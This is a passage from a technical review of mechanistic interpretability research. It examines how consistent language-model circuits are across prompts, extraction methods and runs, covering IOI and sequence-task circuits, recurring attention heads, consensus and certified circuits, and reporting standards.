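| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit transferred almost perfectly in terms of accuracy, but this was because of the ablation. The original circuit lets the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John", and mean ablation blocks the same information from the second "Mary". The heads therefore can't detect that Mary's name is repeated, and the circuit never predicts "John". In the full model, the heads receive information from both repeated names, so its predictions are less certain.

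Nainani and colleagues then restored the paths from the repeated mentions of "Mary", adding 10 edges for two mentions and 20 for three. This lowered the faithfulness to 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. Both extended circuits contain all 26 heads of the original circuit, and 92% and 85% of their edges come from it. They overlap partly because Nainani and colleagues built them from the original circuit, but a search for important heads with path patching also found largely the same ones.

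Nainani and colleagues found a case where the circuit stays almost the same but the usual explanation of how it works fails. The model must have some other way to choose between two repeated names. It does better when the correct name comes first, and head 2.2 attends about twice as much to whichever name appears first, which may partly explain how the model chooses.

### Why these results differ

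The results differ mainly because the researchers varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the prompt's layout, so the same steps still work. Changing the order of the names or the position of the box changes where the relevant information is, and sometimes which information the model needs. Results for subject-verb agreement fit this explanation. Circuits transferred between word-frequency bands within one sentence template, but Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between circuits from two groups of templates.

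The extraction method also affects how different two circuits look. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted circuits for each task with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had one of 0.56. Comparing circuits between prompts is therefore meaningful only if the method stays the same.

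More detailed circuits reveal more differences. Nainani and colleagues' circuits distinguish between token positions, so a repeated "Mary" adds new edges. In a graph that merges all positions, as in the Pythia study, most of these would be the same edges that already handle "John". Franco and colleagues' circuits also distinguish between signals on the same edge. Comparing these circuits can show a difference where the other methods would show none, but the difference may be in the data passing through the mechanism rather than in the mechanism itself.

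The disagreement is smaller than the main results suggest. Most failures between versions of a task were in one direction, and transfer in the Pythia study was also uneven, especially in the largest model.

### A rule for deciding

A fair comparison uses the same extraction method, level of detail and ablation for both circuits, and keeps only each circuit's selected edges. The circuits should be about the same size, and each should match the full model well on its own inputs. Repeated extractions within each group should set the noise floor.

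| Conclusion | Transfer | Further evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | Succeeds in both directions | Swaps made before the answer has formed work as well between groups as within them, or the unshared edges help both groups about equally |
| Two mechanisms | Fails in both directions, even with larger circuits | Ablating each circuit's unshared part mainly harms that circuit's own inputs |
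| Undecided | Succeeds in only one direction | None |

The comparison is also undecided if the further evidence is missing or contradicts the transfer results. To conclude that there is only one mechanism, the researcher also needs a positive control showing that the tests would have detected a second one. If transfer succeeds in only one direction, the researcher should add edges to the circuit that failed and test it again. If the enlarged circuit works on both groups, and an unrelated circuit of the same size doesn't, the original extraction was probably incomplete.

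By this rule, Pythia models from 160 million to 1 billion parameters most likely use the same mechanism to copy common and rare words, at the level of edges between components. The evidence for Pythia-1.4B is weaker because its transfer was very uneven. The small transformers with a cue clearly have two mechanisms. IOI with names and IOI with letters probably involve partly different mechanisms, but this is undecided until someone ablates the parts they don't share. It is also undecided whether GPT-2 small uses different mechanisms for different name orders.

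Chen and colleagues extracted the two IOI sheaves from the same kind of sentence, so testing them on more such sentences would reveal little about whether they compute the same thing. Sentences that repeat both names would be a better test. A sheaf that counts names, as the three-edge chain may do, should have no good way to choose between two names that each occur twice. If one sheaf still gives the right answer and the other doesn't, they are unlikely to be computing the same thing.

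## Finding the heads that recur, and explaining why they do

Circuits that share few edges can still have important parts in common. The 20 penalized IOI sheaves all contain the same 11 edges, and the Pythia circuits for copying words share a small core at every word frequency. Lan and colleagues noticed something similar with attention heads in 2023. In the main part of their paper, they measure how much certain heads matter on three similar tasks, with one circuit per task.

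### Five heads in three sequence tasks

A typical prompt is "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March. Madison born in", which GPT-2 small should continue with "April". The other two tasks use the same sentences with numerals or number words instead of months. The score is the right answer's lead over the last item in the prompt (here "March"), as a percentage of the full model's lead. Lan and colleagues pruned from the last layer to the first and then back again, and stopped when any further removal would have lowered the score below 80%.

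The circuits for numerals, number words and months contain 14, 19 and 13 heads. Together they use 23 of the model's 144 heads, and eight heads are in all three. Three random sets of these sizes would share 0.2 heads on average.

A head counts as important if removing it from the circuit lowers the score by at least 20 percentage points on every task. Four heads meet this standard. Head 1.5 comes close on two of the tasks but isn't in the months circuit. Each cell in the table gives the drop in points when the head is removed from the circuit, followed by the drop when it is removed from the full model.

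| Head | Proposed role | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Detects repeated tokens | 44 / 5 | 79 / 92 | 52 / 30 |
| 1.5 | Links items of the same type | 28 / 14 | 19 / 38 | – / 13 |
| 4.4 | Links neighboring items of a sequence | 33 / 13 | 34 / 52 | 73 / 54 |
| 7.11 | Passes sequence information to the last token | 42 / 47 | 45 / 62 | 45 / 47 |
| 9.1 | Produces the next item | 35 / 9 | 28 / 30 | 43 / 44 |

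The proposed roles are based mostly on where the heads attend. In one test, the prompts contained months in the right order and numerals in a random order. Head 1.5 linked months with months and numerals with numerals, while head 4.4 linked only the months. Head 0.1 also appears in the standard IOI circuit as a duplicate-token head. Lan and colleagues think it responds to the repeated wording of the sentences rather than to the sequence.

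The evidence is strongest for the role of head 9.1. Applying its weights to a numeral put the next numeral among the top five resulting tokens 87% of the time, compared with 3% for an average head. But the head doesn't do this for months. Given "August", it produces "eighth" and "ninth", so its large effect on the months task probably depends on later components, most likely MLP 9. At that MLP, the model's intermediate prediction changed from the last item in the prompt to the next item in the sequence on at least 97% of the prompts with numerals or months.

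Lan and colleagues then looked for similar heads in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads, and found three that mattered on all three tasks.

| Head | Similar head in GPT-2 small | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 4.4 | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| 16.0 | unclear | 27 | 14 | 14 |
| 20.17 | 9.1 | 57 | 40 | 27 |

For this model they lowered the threshold from 20 points to 12. At 20 points, only head 20.17 would have qualified. The resemblance to GPT-2 is therefore reasonable evidence that both models have a head that produces the next item, but weaker evidence that they share the rest of the mechanism.

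### Why pruning keeps some heads and varies the others

A few heads can recur across circuits while the others vary. Suppose a model's score is the sum of its heads' contributions, with one head contributing 70 points and six contributing 5 each, for a total of 100. If a circuit must score at least 80, it needs the 70-point head and any two or more of the others.

Pruning always keeps the large head, because the other six contribute only 30 points together. It can remove any four of the small heads, which leaves 70 + 5 + 5 = 80. There are 15 ways to choose the two that stay, so the model has 15 equally good circuits. The large head is in all 15, and each small head is in five. The average Jaccard index between two different circuits is 0.37.

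In this example, a head must appear in every circuit if removing it lowers performance by more than the 20 points the floor allows. If the floor were 25, either the large head alone or any five of the small heads would be a valid circuit, so no head would appear in every circuit.

Lan and colleagues' results fit part of this explanation. Their three circuits scored 81.0%, 81.1% and 80.3%, so pruning had used up almost all of the allowed drop in score. Even heads worth only 3 or 4 points had to stay, and removing heads in a different order might well have kept different ones.

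However, the heads' effects don't add up as they do in the example. The drops for the 14 heads in the numerals circuit total 267 points, though the circuit could lose only 81. Heads that depend on one another would produce this pattern. If three heads work in sequence and the task fails if any one is removed, each appears to be worth the whole score. A recurring head may therefore perform only a small part of the computation.

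An important function may also have no recurring head. Suppose the large head needs a signal that either of two additional heads, X and Y, can supply. Pruning keeps only one of the two, so there are now 30 circuits, half with X and half with Y. Removing both X and Y from the full model lowers the score from 100 to 30, the same as removing the large head. The signal is therefore as important as the large head, but X and Y each appear in only half of the circuits.

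*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma, 2020) calls a set of neurons vital if deactivating it eliminates the behavior. By a similar definition, X and Y are vital as a pair but not individually, so counting individual heads would miss their importance. If heads are always removed in the same order, X might appear in every circuit and Y in none.

Conversely, heads can recur even though the task doesn't need them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that pruning can stop at a circuit from which it can't remove any single component, but could still remove a pair. For example, suppose one head adds 25 points, another subtracts 25, and the rest of the model scores 100 without them. If a valid circuit must score between 80 and 120, pruning can't remove either head alone, because the score would become 75 or 125. If the rest of the model is indispensable, every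 pruning run will keep both heads, even though removing both would leave the score at 100.

### Does every solution need the head?

A head may recur because it performs a step the model can't do any other way. Removing the head from the full model tests this, because all the possible replacements are still there.

Head 7.11 does well on this test. Removing it from GPT-2 small lowers performance by 47 to 62 points on the three tasks, which is even more than removing it from the circuits does. Any replacements in the model evidently make up for only part of the loss.

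Removing head 0.1 lowers performance on numerals by 44 points in the circuit but by only 5 in the full model, so something outside the circuit can compensate. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model has backup paths for numerals. The order of pruning may explain why the circuit contains head 0.1 and not its backups. Head 0.1 is in the first layer, so the first sweep tested it only after all the later layers. By then, pruning had already removed many of the components that might have replaced it.

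On number words, though, removing head 0.1 from the full model lowers performance by 92 points. So a head that is replaceable on one task can be almost indispensable on a very similar one.

Another possible explanation is that the recurring heads write directly to the output, which would make their effects easy for an extraction method to detect. This could apply to the name-mover heads in IOI, but not to most of the heads in the sequence tasks. Heads 0.1, 1.5 and 4.4 are in the first five layers, and 7.11 is proposed to pass information to other components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also found that the highest-scoring 1% of components in its circuits were concentrated in the early and middle layers, except for addition in two models.

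### The same heads in different tasks

A head might also recur because the model uses it for many tasks. The best-known evidence for this is from Merullo and colleagues, who in October 2023 compared IOI with a task about colored objects in GPT-2 medium. In the second task, the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the color of one of them.

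They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then worked backwards to the heads that influence those, keeping the most important 2% at each stage. The two circuits share 78% of their heads. In both, some heads detect a repeated word (the name or the object) and others copy the answer to the output. The circuits differ mainly in the middle, where inhibition heads in IOI steer the copying heads away from the wrong name, while three other heads in the color task steer them towards the right color.

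The model got 49.6% of the color questions right, although it always chose one of the three colors in the question. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active but weren't attending to the wrong colors. They forced the three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colors. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

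That increase isn't surprising, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The effect on the copying heads is more informative. They paid less attention to the wrong colors, as the account of IOI predicts, even though the researchers hadn't changed them directly. This suggests that the shared heads interact in the same way in both tasks.

Sharing was much less common with other tasks. Only three of the 18 components in the Greater-Than circuit were also in the IOI circuit. Four of the 16 components in the circuit for naming a country's capital were also in both the IOI and color circuits, and all four were copying heads. The copying heads in GPT-2 medium therefore seem to serve several tasks that require the model to retrieve an answer, but they don't serve every task.

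The results were also weaker in larger models. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output in each task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. But five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL had the same function on the color task, even though they weren't in its top ten. The analysis was preliminary, and with lists this short, a small difference in importance can make it look as if the tasks use different heads.

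More recent studies have also found both shared and separate heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied how models reuse material from the prompt. Searches based on different relations between words found different sets of heads, but repeatedly recovered a component that worked across relations.

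A head shared by two tasks may not do the same thing in both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes which facts a shared head responds to from how its output affects later components, either of which may change with the task. Counting shared heads can't detect either change, but an intervention like the one on the color task can detect the second.

### The same roles with different heads

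A role can also outlast the head that performs it. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. They used EAP-IG to extract circuits for four tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, at many points during training.

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens, then suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, the model's main successor head (a head that produces the next item in a sequence), lost that role towards the end of training, just as head 11.0 took it on. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

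To find out whether the IOI algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured three of its steps:

- the contribution of the name-mover heads, and of heads that suppress repeated words, to the output
- the influence of the S-inhibition heads on those heads
- the influence of the induction and duplicate-token heads on the S-inhibition heads

They scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the heads with that role by the effect of ablating everything that could act at that point. For example, if ablating the name-mover and suppression heads reduced the logit difference by 2.4, and ablating every head that could affect the output reduced it by 3, the score would be 80%. They tested each model between 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, starting when its circuit first formed. The scores were stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first of the three steps.

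This is good evidence that the roles persisted while the heads changed, but weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stayed the same, because the researchers measured only the steps they had found at the end of training. With a score of 50%, another route could still produce much of the behavior. The circuits also varied somewhat between models, since Pythia-160M's had no duplicate-token heads and the larger models' did.

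Model families may also implement the same role differently. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models with about 1 billion parameters and found that the heads and the type of attention pattern that mattered for IOI both varied between them.

To count recurring heads, researchers therefore have to use a fixed model at a fixed point in training. Across models, they have to match heads by what they do. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) does this for models trained from different random seeds by comparing how strongly heads attend from each token to every other token.

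### Consistent circuits that aren't specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises the main challenge to reading much into recurrence, which is that a component may recur in the circuits for a task only because the model needs it for everything.

For each of its six tasks and five models, the study extracted a separate circuit from each of 1,000 examples, keeping the highest-scoring 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these 1,000 circuits. The study did this once with whole heads and MLPs, and again with individual neurons inside the MLPs. It used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and RelP calculates gradients in a different way.

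They measured two properties. Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the damage from ablating the task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five:

specificity gap = drop in accuracy from own circuit − average drop from other tasks' circuits

If removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other circuits lowered it by 55 points on average, the gap would be 5 points.

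| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Number in each model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were thus consistent but barely specific. In circuits of neurons, different examples of a task used mostly different neurons, but ablating the few that recurred harmed that task much more than other tasks. Replacing activations with their means instead of zeros gave the same pattern.

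With EAP-IG, ablating a task's circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy far more than ablating a random set with the same number of each. The difference averaged 56% of the model's original accuracy. With RelP it averaged only 11%, so the RelP results are weaker evidence about important components.

Part of the consistency seems to come from the method. In the two Gemma-2 models, each example's circuit could include up to 24 components, and about 20 to 24 of the components EAP-IG chose were MLPs. Each model has only 26 MLPs, so any two selections of 24 must share at least 22, whatever the examples or tasks. High consistency and overlap were therefore almost guaranteed.

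The small specificity gap may have a similar cause. A model without most of its MLPs probably can't do any of the tasks, so it would hardly matter which task's circuit the researchers removed. With RelP, which selected more attention heads in the Gemma models, the average gap was about 13 points in those models and close to zero in the other three.

For these reasons, the study is stronger evidence about MLPs than about recurring attention heads. Merullo and colleagues compared only heads, so the 78% overlap they found can't come from shared MLPs. The low overlap with Greater-Than also shows that the heads in their circuits weren't needed for every task.

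Some recurring heads do seem to have very general roles, though. In Llama-3.2-3B, three attention heads were in the circuits for all six tasks. The researchers examined where these heads attended from the last token of the prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text. Heads often do this when they have nothing useful to attend to.
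- Head 9.21 divided its attention mainly between that marker and the rest of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.
- Head 15.18 attended to whatever the task was about. In addition, 34% of its attention went to the digits, and in IOI, 47% went to the names.

The other tasks suggest that head 15.18 has a much broader role than IOI alone would indicate. The head would recur in circuits for IOI, and a researcher who studied only that task might reasonably describe it as a head that looks at names.

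### Could the methods share a bias?

Lan and colleagues wrote that important heads recur regardless of the method, but all the methods might favor the same kind of component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* makes such a general bias less likely, since its two methods often disagreed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 between their scores for the same components. A component that both methods select is therefore less likely to have been selected because of a quirk in one of them.

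The disagreement also makes recurrence under a single method less convincing. In this study, the choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. Even if a hundred runs of EAP-IG all found the same component, the cause could be a bias in EAP-IG.

Which components recur can also depend on the prompts. The researchers repeated part of the study in Gemma-2-2B with features, which are patterns of activation that a separately trained network identifies. For IOI, they found 256 features that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. Ablating all of them left the model's accuracy at 100%. But when they ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

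They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name vary from example to example. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the individual sets contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features, and a larger ablation usually does more damage. Still, the result shows that a part can recur because the prompts are similar, without being necessary for the answer.

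### What recurrence is evidence for

If a pruning method keeps a head in every run, it has found no acceptable circuit without that head. The head therefore probably matters under the conditions of those runs, which include the floor, the order of removal and the replacement signal. To show that the full model depends on the head, a researcher should also remove it from the full model. To show that the head's role is specific to the task, the researcher also needs to test the effect of removing it on unrelated tasks that the model does equally well.

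By these standards, head 7.11 is the strongest case among the five in GPT-2 small. The full model depends on it in all three sequence tasks, and it isn't in the standard IOI circuit. The same is true of head 4.4, except that the model depends on it much less for numerals. Head 9.1 matters for number words and months but is largely replaceable for numerals. Head 0.1 is the least specific, since it also detects repeated names in IOI. These conclusions would be firmer if each task had several circuits, extracted in different orders and with a second method.

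A recurring component is more informative when few components recur. Most of the heads and MLPs in one example's circuit recur in other examples, and many also recur in other tasks, so we learn little about how the model does a particular task from finding another one that recurs. Very few neurons recur. Ablating these neurons harms their own task most, except in IOI, where it had no effect on accuracy. *Weight Patching* (2026) found a similar pattern across six instruction-following tasks. The general roles of heads and neurons were the same in each task, but restoring the neurons identified for one task usually helped that task most.

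A head that appears in only half of the circuits may be just as important as one that appears in all of them. To test this, a researcher can check which heads appear in the other half instead, then remove the original head and each possible substitute from the full model, separately and together. If the model performs well with one of the two heads removed, whichever it is, but fails with both removed, then either head can probably perform the same essential step.

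## Summarising many circuits in one statement

A researcher with dozens of circuits for one task can't represent them all in a single diagram. In 2023, Lan and colleagues instead reported the "big picture", meaning the overall scores and the most important heads. The most important components stayed the same when they built their corrupted prompts in other ways, such as by repeating or reordering the items of a sequence, which gives this approach some support. But one team chose the method, metric and cut-off, and an analyst who made other choices might summarise the same model differently.

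### Counting votes

The simplest way to combine circuits is to count how often each edge appears. An edge's inclusion frequency is the share of runs that select it. Suppose head C writes the answer to the output, and it works if it receives a signal from either head A or head B. Five runs might look like this:

| Edge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Inclusion frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
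| C → output | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| A → C | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 0.6 |
| B → C | no | no | yes | no | yes | 0.4 |
| D → output | no | no | no | yes | no | 0.2 |

A consensus circuit keeps only the edges that appear in every run, which leaves C → output. This circuit can't do the task, because head C receives no signal. A majority vote also keeps A → C, and that circuit works. But if a third head could replace A or B, each of the three might appear in a third of the runs, and the vote would drop all three edges into C. Researchers therefore have to test the combined circuit, since it may be one that no run produced.

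The frequencies also don't show that every run in the table includes exactly one of A → C and B → C. If the two edges appeared independently, about a quarter of the runs would include both and another quarter neither. Looking for edges into the same component that rarely appear together is a quick way to find possible substitutes.

### Core, contingent and noise edges

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) sorts edges into three groups by the share of circuits that include them. Core edges appear in every circuit, contingent edges in at least half but not all, and noise edges in fewer than half. In the example, A → C is contingent and B → C is noise. A and B do the same job, so "noise" is a misleading name for B → C.

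CIRCUS starts from a single attribution graph, which maps how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. It repeats only the pruning, using different thresholds for nodes and edges each time. If each setting were simply stricter than the last, the core would be identical to the strictest circuit and the vote would add nothing. Parekh therefore crosses the thresholds, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another keeps many nodes but few edges.

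The main test used nine settings on 50 short factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from different settings had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama. The core was identical to one of the nine circuits on only 8 of the 70 prompts, so it was usually a new circuit.

Patching provides the best evidence that the core matters. On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the core's nodes with their values from a prompt that has a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in any of the circuits. The core therefore produces more than half of the effect of patching all those nodes, but a summary that mentions only the core omits much of the rest.

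Parekh also reports that the core retains 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. These figures are hard to interpret. Parekh defines them as shares of one total, but in a separate analysis with three settings, the core had 78% of the influence and the contingent edges had 45%, which adds up to more than 100%. An edge's inclusion frequency was only weakly related to the estimated effect of ablating it, with a rank correlation of 0.29.

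As Parekh acknowledges, the frequencies depend on the settings. In the three-setting analysis, 625 of about 25,000 edges were core, but a different set of three thresholds gave 887. Mixing extraction methods makes the problem worse. If EAP-IG always selects an edge and ACDC never does, the edge's frequency is 0.9 when nine of the ten runs use EAP-IG, and 0.5 when each method has five runs. An inclusion frequency is therefore not the probability that an edge belongs to the mechanism, and giving a separate frequency for each method is clearer.

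### A guarantee against changes in the data

Méloux and colleagues showed that resampling the prompts can change a circuit considerably. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use a vote to limit this. Their procedure works with any extraction method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, such as 60%.
2. Extract a circuit from the examples that remain.
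3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component is in the circuit.
4. Certify a component as "in" if its inclusion frequency is above a threshold τ, such as 95%, and as "out" if it is below 1 − τ. Otherwise abstain, which leaves the component out of the final circuit.

The last step also allows for sampling error, so that the result holds with 99.9% confidence.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. Suppose someone changes r of the examples. This makes no difference to a run that deletes all r of them, which happens with probability p^r. The true inclusion frequency therefore can't fall by more than 1 − p^r. A component that starts above τ will still be in at least half of the runs if τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5. Solving for r gives

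r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing a single example. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 changes on larger datasets. With τ = 0.95, that would require deleting about 99% of the examples in every run.

A certified edge is guaranteed to keep its majority after the changes, but the procedure may not return the same circuit. The paper's theorem also states that a certified component stays certified, which doesn't follow. Suppose the extraction method includes an edge whenever at least one of six particular examples survives the deletion. With a deletion probability of p = 0.6, this happens in 95.3% of runs, so the edge is certified. If someone removes one of the six examples, the frequency drops to 92.2%, and the procedure abstains.

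Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image models and on GPT-2 small, where they used EAP-IG. For IOI, the best certified circuit got every prompt right with 12.9% of the model's edges, while ordinary EAP-IG needed 30%. For Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. They tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best result, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The IOI circuit is still large, at about 4,200 edges. They report that certified circuits are similar across random seeds, which is expected because each is the result of 1,000 votes.

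The guarantee covers only changes to the dataset, not changes to the extraction method. If two edges are interchangeable, the procedure might certify the first as "in" and the second as "out" with one extraction method, and do the reverse with another.

### Whether two analysts would reach the same summary

Even if the circuits have different edges, a broad statement such as "most of the computation happens in the late layers" might hold for all of them. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested such statements for IOI in GPT-2 small. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to document how their high-risk systems work. A circuit is weak evidence for such a document if a second competent analyst would have reached an incompatible explanation.

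Mahale varied seven choices, taking every option from published code, and registered the plan before running the main experiment. The last column of this table gives the share of pairs of analyses that still disagreed when both used the same option for that choice.

| Choice | Options | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Extraction objective | 7 | 70.2% |
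| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven objectives crashed in the published software, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of these (52.3%), no circuit met the threshold, so only 7,561 produced a claim. Claims came from almost every combination that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage from removing the circuit, but from only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which scores the circuit alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%.

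A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Of all pairs of combinations of choices, 73.2% gave different statements. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the combinations, and the second most common, "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it, came from 28.5%. No single choice was responsible, since most pairs still gave different statements even when the metric was fixed.

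Mahale proposes that a statement is fit for official documents only if its most common version covers a set share of the combinations, which should be at least 80%. None of the six forms of statement in the study met this standard. The simplest had only two possible versions, and the more common one covered 72.9%.

### What the disagreement consists of

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When the statement names only the dominant layers, 57.3% of pairs disagree. When Mahale also compares only circuits with the same number of edges, 27.1% do. For the full statement, the figure at fixed size is almost the same (27.5%), and it breaks down as follows:

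| Edges in the circuit | Combinations | Disagreement between extracted circuits | Disagreement between random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 to 200 | 1,449 | 33.8% to 57.9% | 63.7% to 73.1% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 or 2,000 | 692 | 51.3% to 57.1% | 0% |
| 5,000 or 10,000 | 2,692 | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of 10-edge circuits make up 53% of the same-size pairs, and pairs of 10,000-edge circuits make up another 36%. So the overall figure is mostly an average of two extremes, and few researchers would try to interpret a circuit of either size. At sizes closer to those of published circuits, around half of the pairs disagree.

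The last column shows why agreement alone is a poor goal. Random circuits with at least 1,000 edges always agree because they involve every head and MLP in the model, so they all produce the same statement. This made random circuits look more consistent than extracted ones when Mahale combined all the sizes (67.7% of random pairs disagreed, against 73.2% of extracted pairs). With size fixed, extracted circuits are more consistent, with 27.5% of pairs disagreeing, against 42.3% for random circuits. The extracted circuits do contain information, but a statement that random circuits would also support is not evidence about the mechanism.

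Mahale's circuits also had little in common structurally, with the median pair sharing 4% of their combined edges. They were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't one mechanism described in different words, as Bayat Makou and colleagues had found for common and rare words in Pythia.

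That conclusion is too strong, because many of the circuits don't work. The 10-edge circuits make up a third of the total and average about 51% accuracy, no better than guessing. Unrelated guesses produce a kappa near zero whatever mechanism the model uses. Kappa was also low for larger circuits, but that alone doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ. The study better supports the claim that analysts following published practice can reach contradictory summaries than the claim that GPT-2 small has many good circuits for IOI. Testing the second claim would require repeating the comparison with only the circuits that match the full model well.

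The form of the statement may also cause some of the disagreement. The standard IOI circuit has important heads from layer 0 to layer 10, so asking which part of the model dominates forces a choice between steps that are all necessary. Of Mahale's circuits, 47.9% indicated that early layers dominate and 43.6% that late layers do. A statement describing each part's role might have been more stable, but Mahale didn't test one.

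These findings come from one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M with a slightly smaller set of combinations, but hadn't done so when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### A summary that is more stable than the edges

Some summaries change less than the circuits behind them. *CircuitSteer* uses circuits of features to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's residual stream to change its behavior. Each layer's vector is the average of the directions of all the circuit's features in that layer. For two behaviors in Gemma-2-2B, writing toxic text and agreeing with the user, the researchers built circuits from two random samples of examples. They compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

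| Behavior | Jaccard index, edges | Jaccard index, features | Cosine similarity of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The vectors also changed the model's behavior by similar amounts in both samples. But cosine similarity and the Jaccard index are on different scales. If two equally large sets of features have a Jaccard index of J, and the features point in unrelated directions, the cosine similarity of their averages is 2J / (1 + J). This gives 0.93 for toxic text and 0.77 for agreeing with the user. For toxic text, the shared features are therefore enough to explain the high cosine similarity. For agreeing with the user, the vectors are more stable than the circuits even allowing for the different scales, presumably because the features that differ between samples point in similar directions.

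This stability depends on the contrasting examples. When the researchers kept the examples of agreement but drew new contrasting examples from the same source, the cosine similarity fell to 0.45, and the effect on behavior fell from 0.070 to 0.014. The vectors had no effect when the contrast was ordinary web text. A steering vector also summarises only what the circuits can be used for, and gives little information about how the model produces the behavior.

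Rankings can also be more stable than the individual results behind them. Sheng and Fu ranked three training conditions by the size of the circuits they produced, and the order stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. The order changed at one point when they allowed a larger loss in performance, so even a ranking should be reported with the allowed loss.

### What to report

Readers can judge a summary only if it gives enough detail for them to reproduce it. Sheng and Fu recommend stating which graph the circuit comes from and whether queries and keys are separate nodes in it. They also recommend reporting the extraction rule and threshold, how the method scores components and breaks ties, the random baseline, the level at which circuits are compared, and any control tests.

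*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem from an outside auditor's perspective. It cites two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of how a network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right but that their methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues propose that researchers publish the model version, code, prompts, seeds, thresholds and type of intervention in a structured format, so that others can recalculate the results. An auditor would then reproduce some of the results, repeat the analysis with other metrics, prompts and seeds, and look for redundant components.

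They also built a simple tool that uses a language model to check a written explanation against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of an IOI circuit met eight of them, including evidence that the circuit is necessary and sufficient. It failed the other two because it included no tests with several seeds or different ways of breaking ties during pruning, which are the checks most likely to reveal a second circuit. The tool checks only whether the text describes such evidence, not whether the evidence is correct, and Lan, Oozeer and colleagues warn against treating any checklist as proof of quality.

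The template below combines these recommendations with Mahale's advice to report discarded runs for each setting. **The example is illustrative, and all of its results are invented.**

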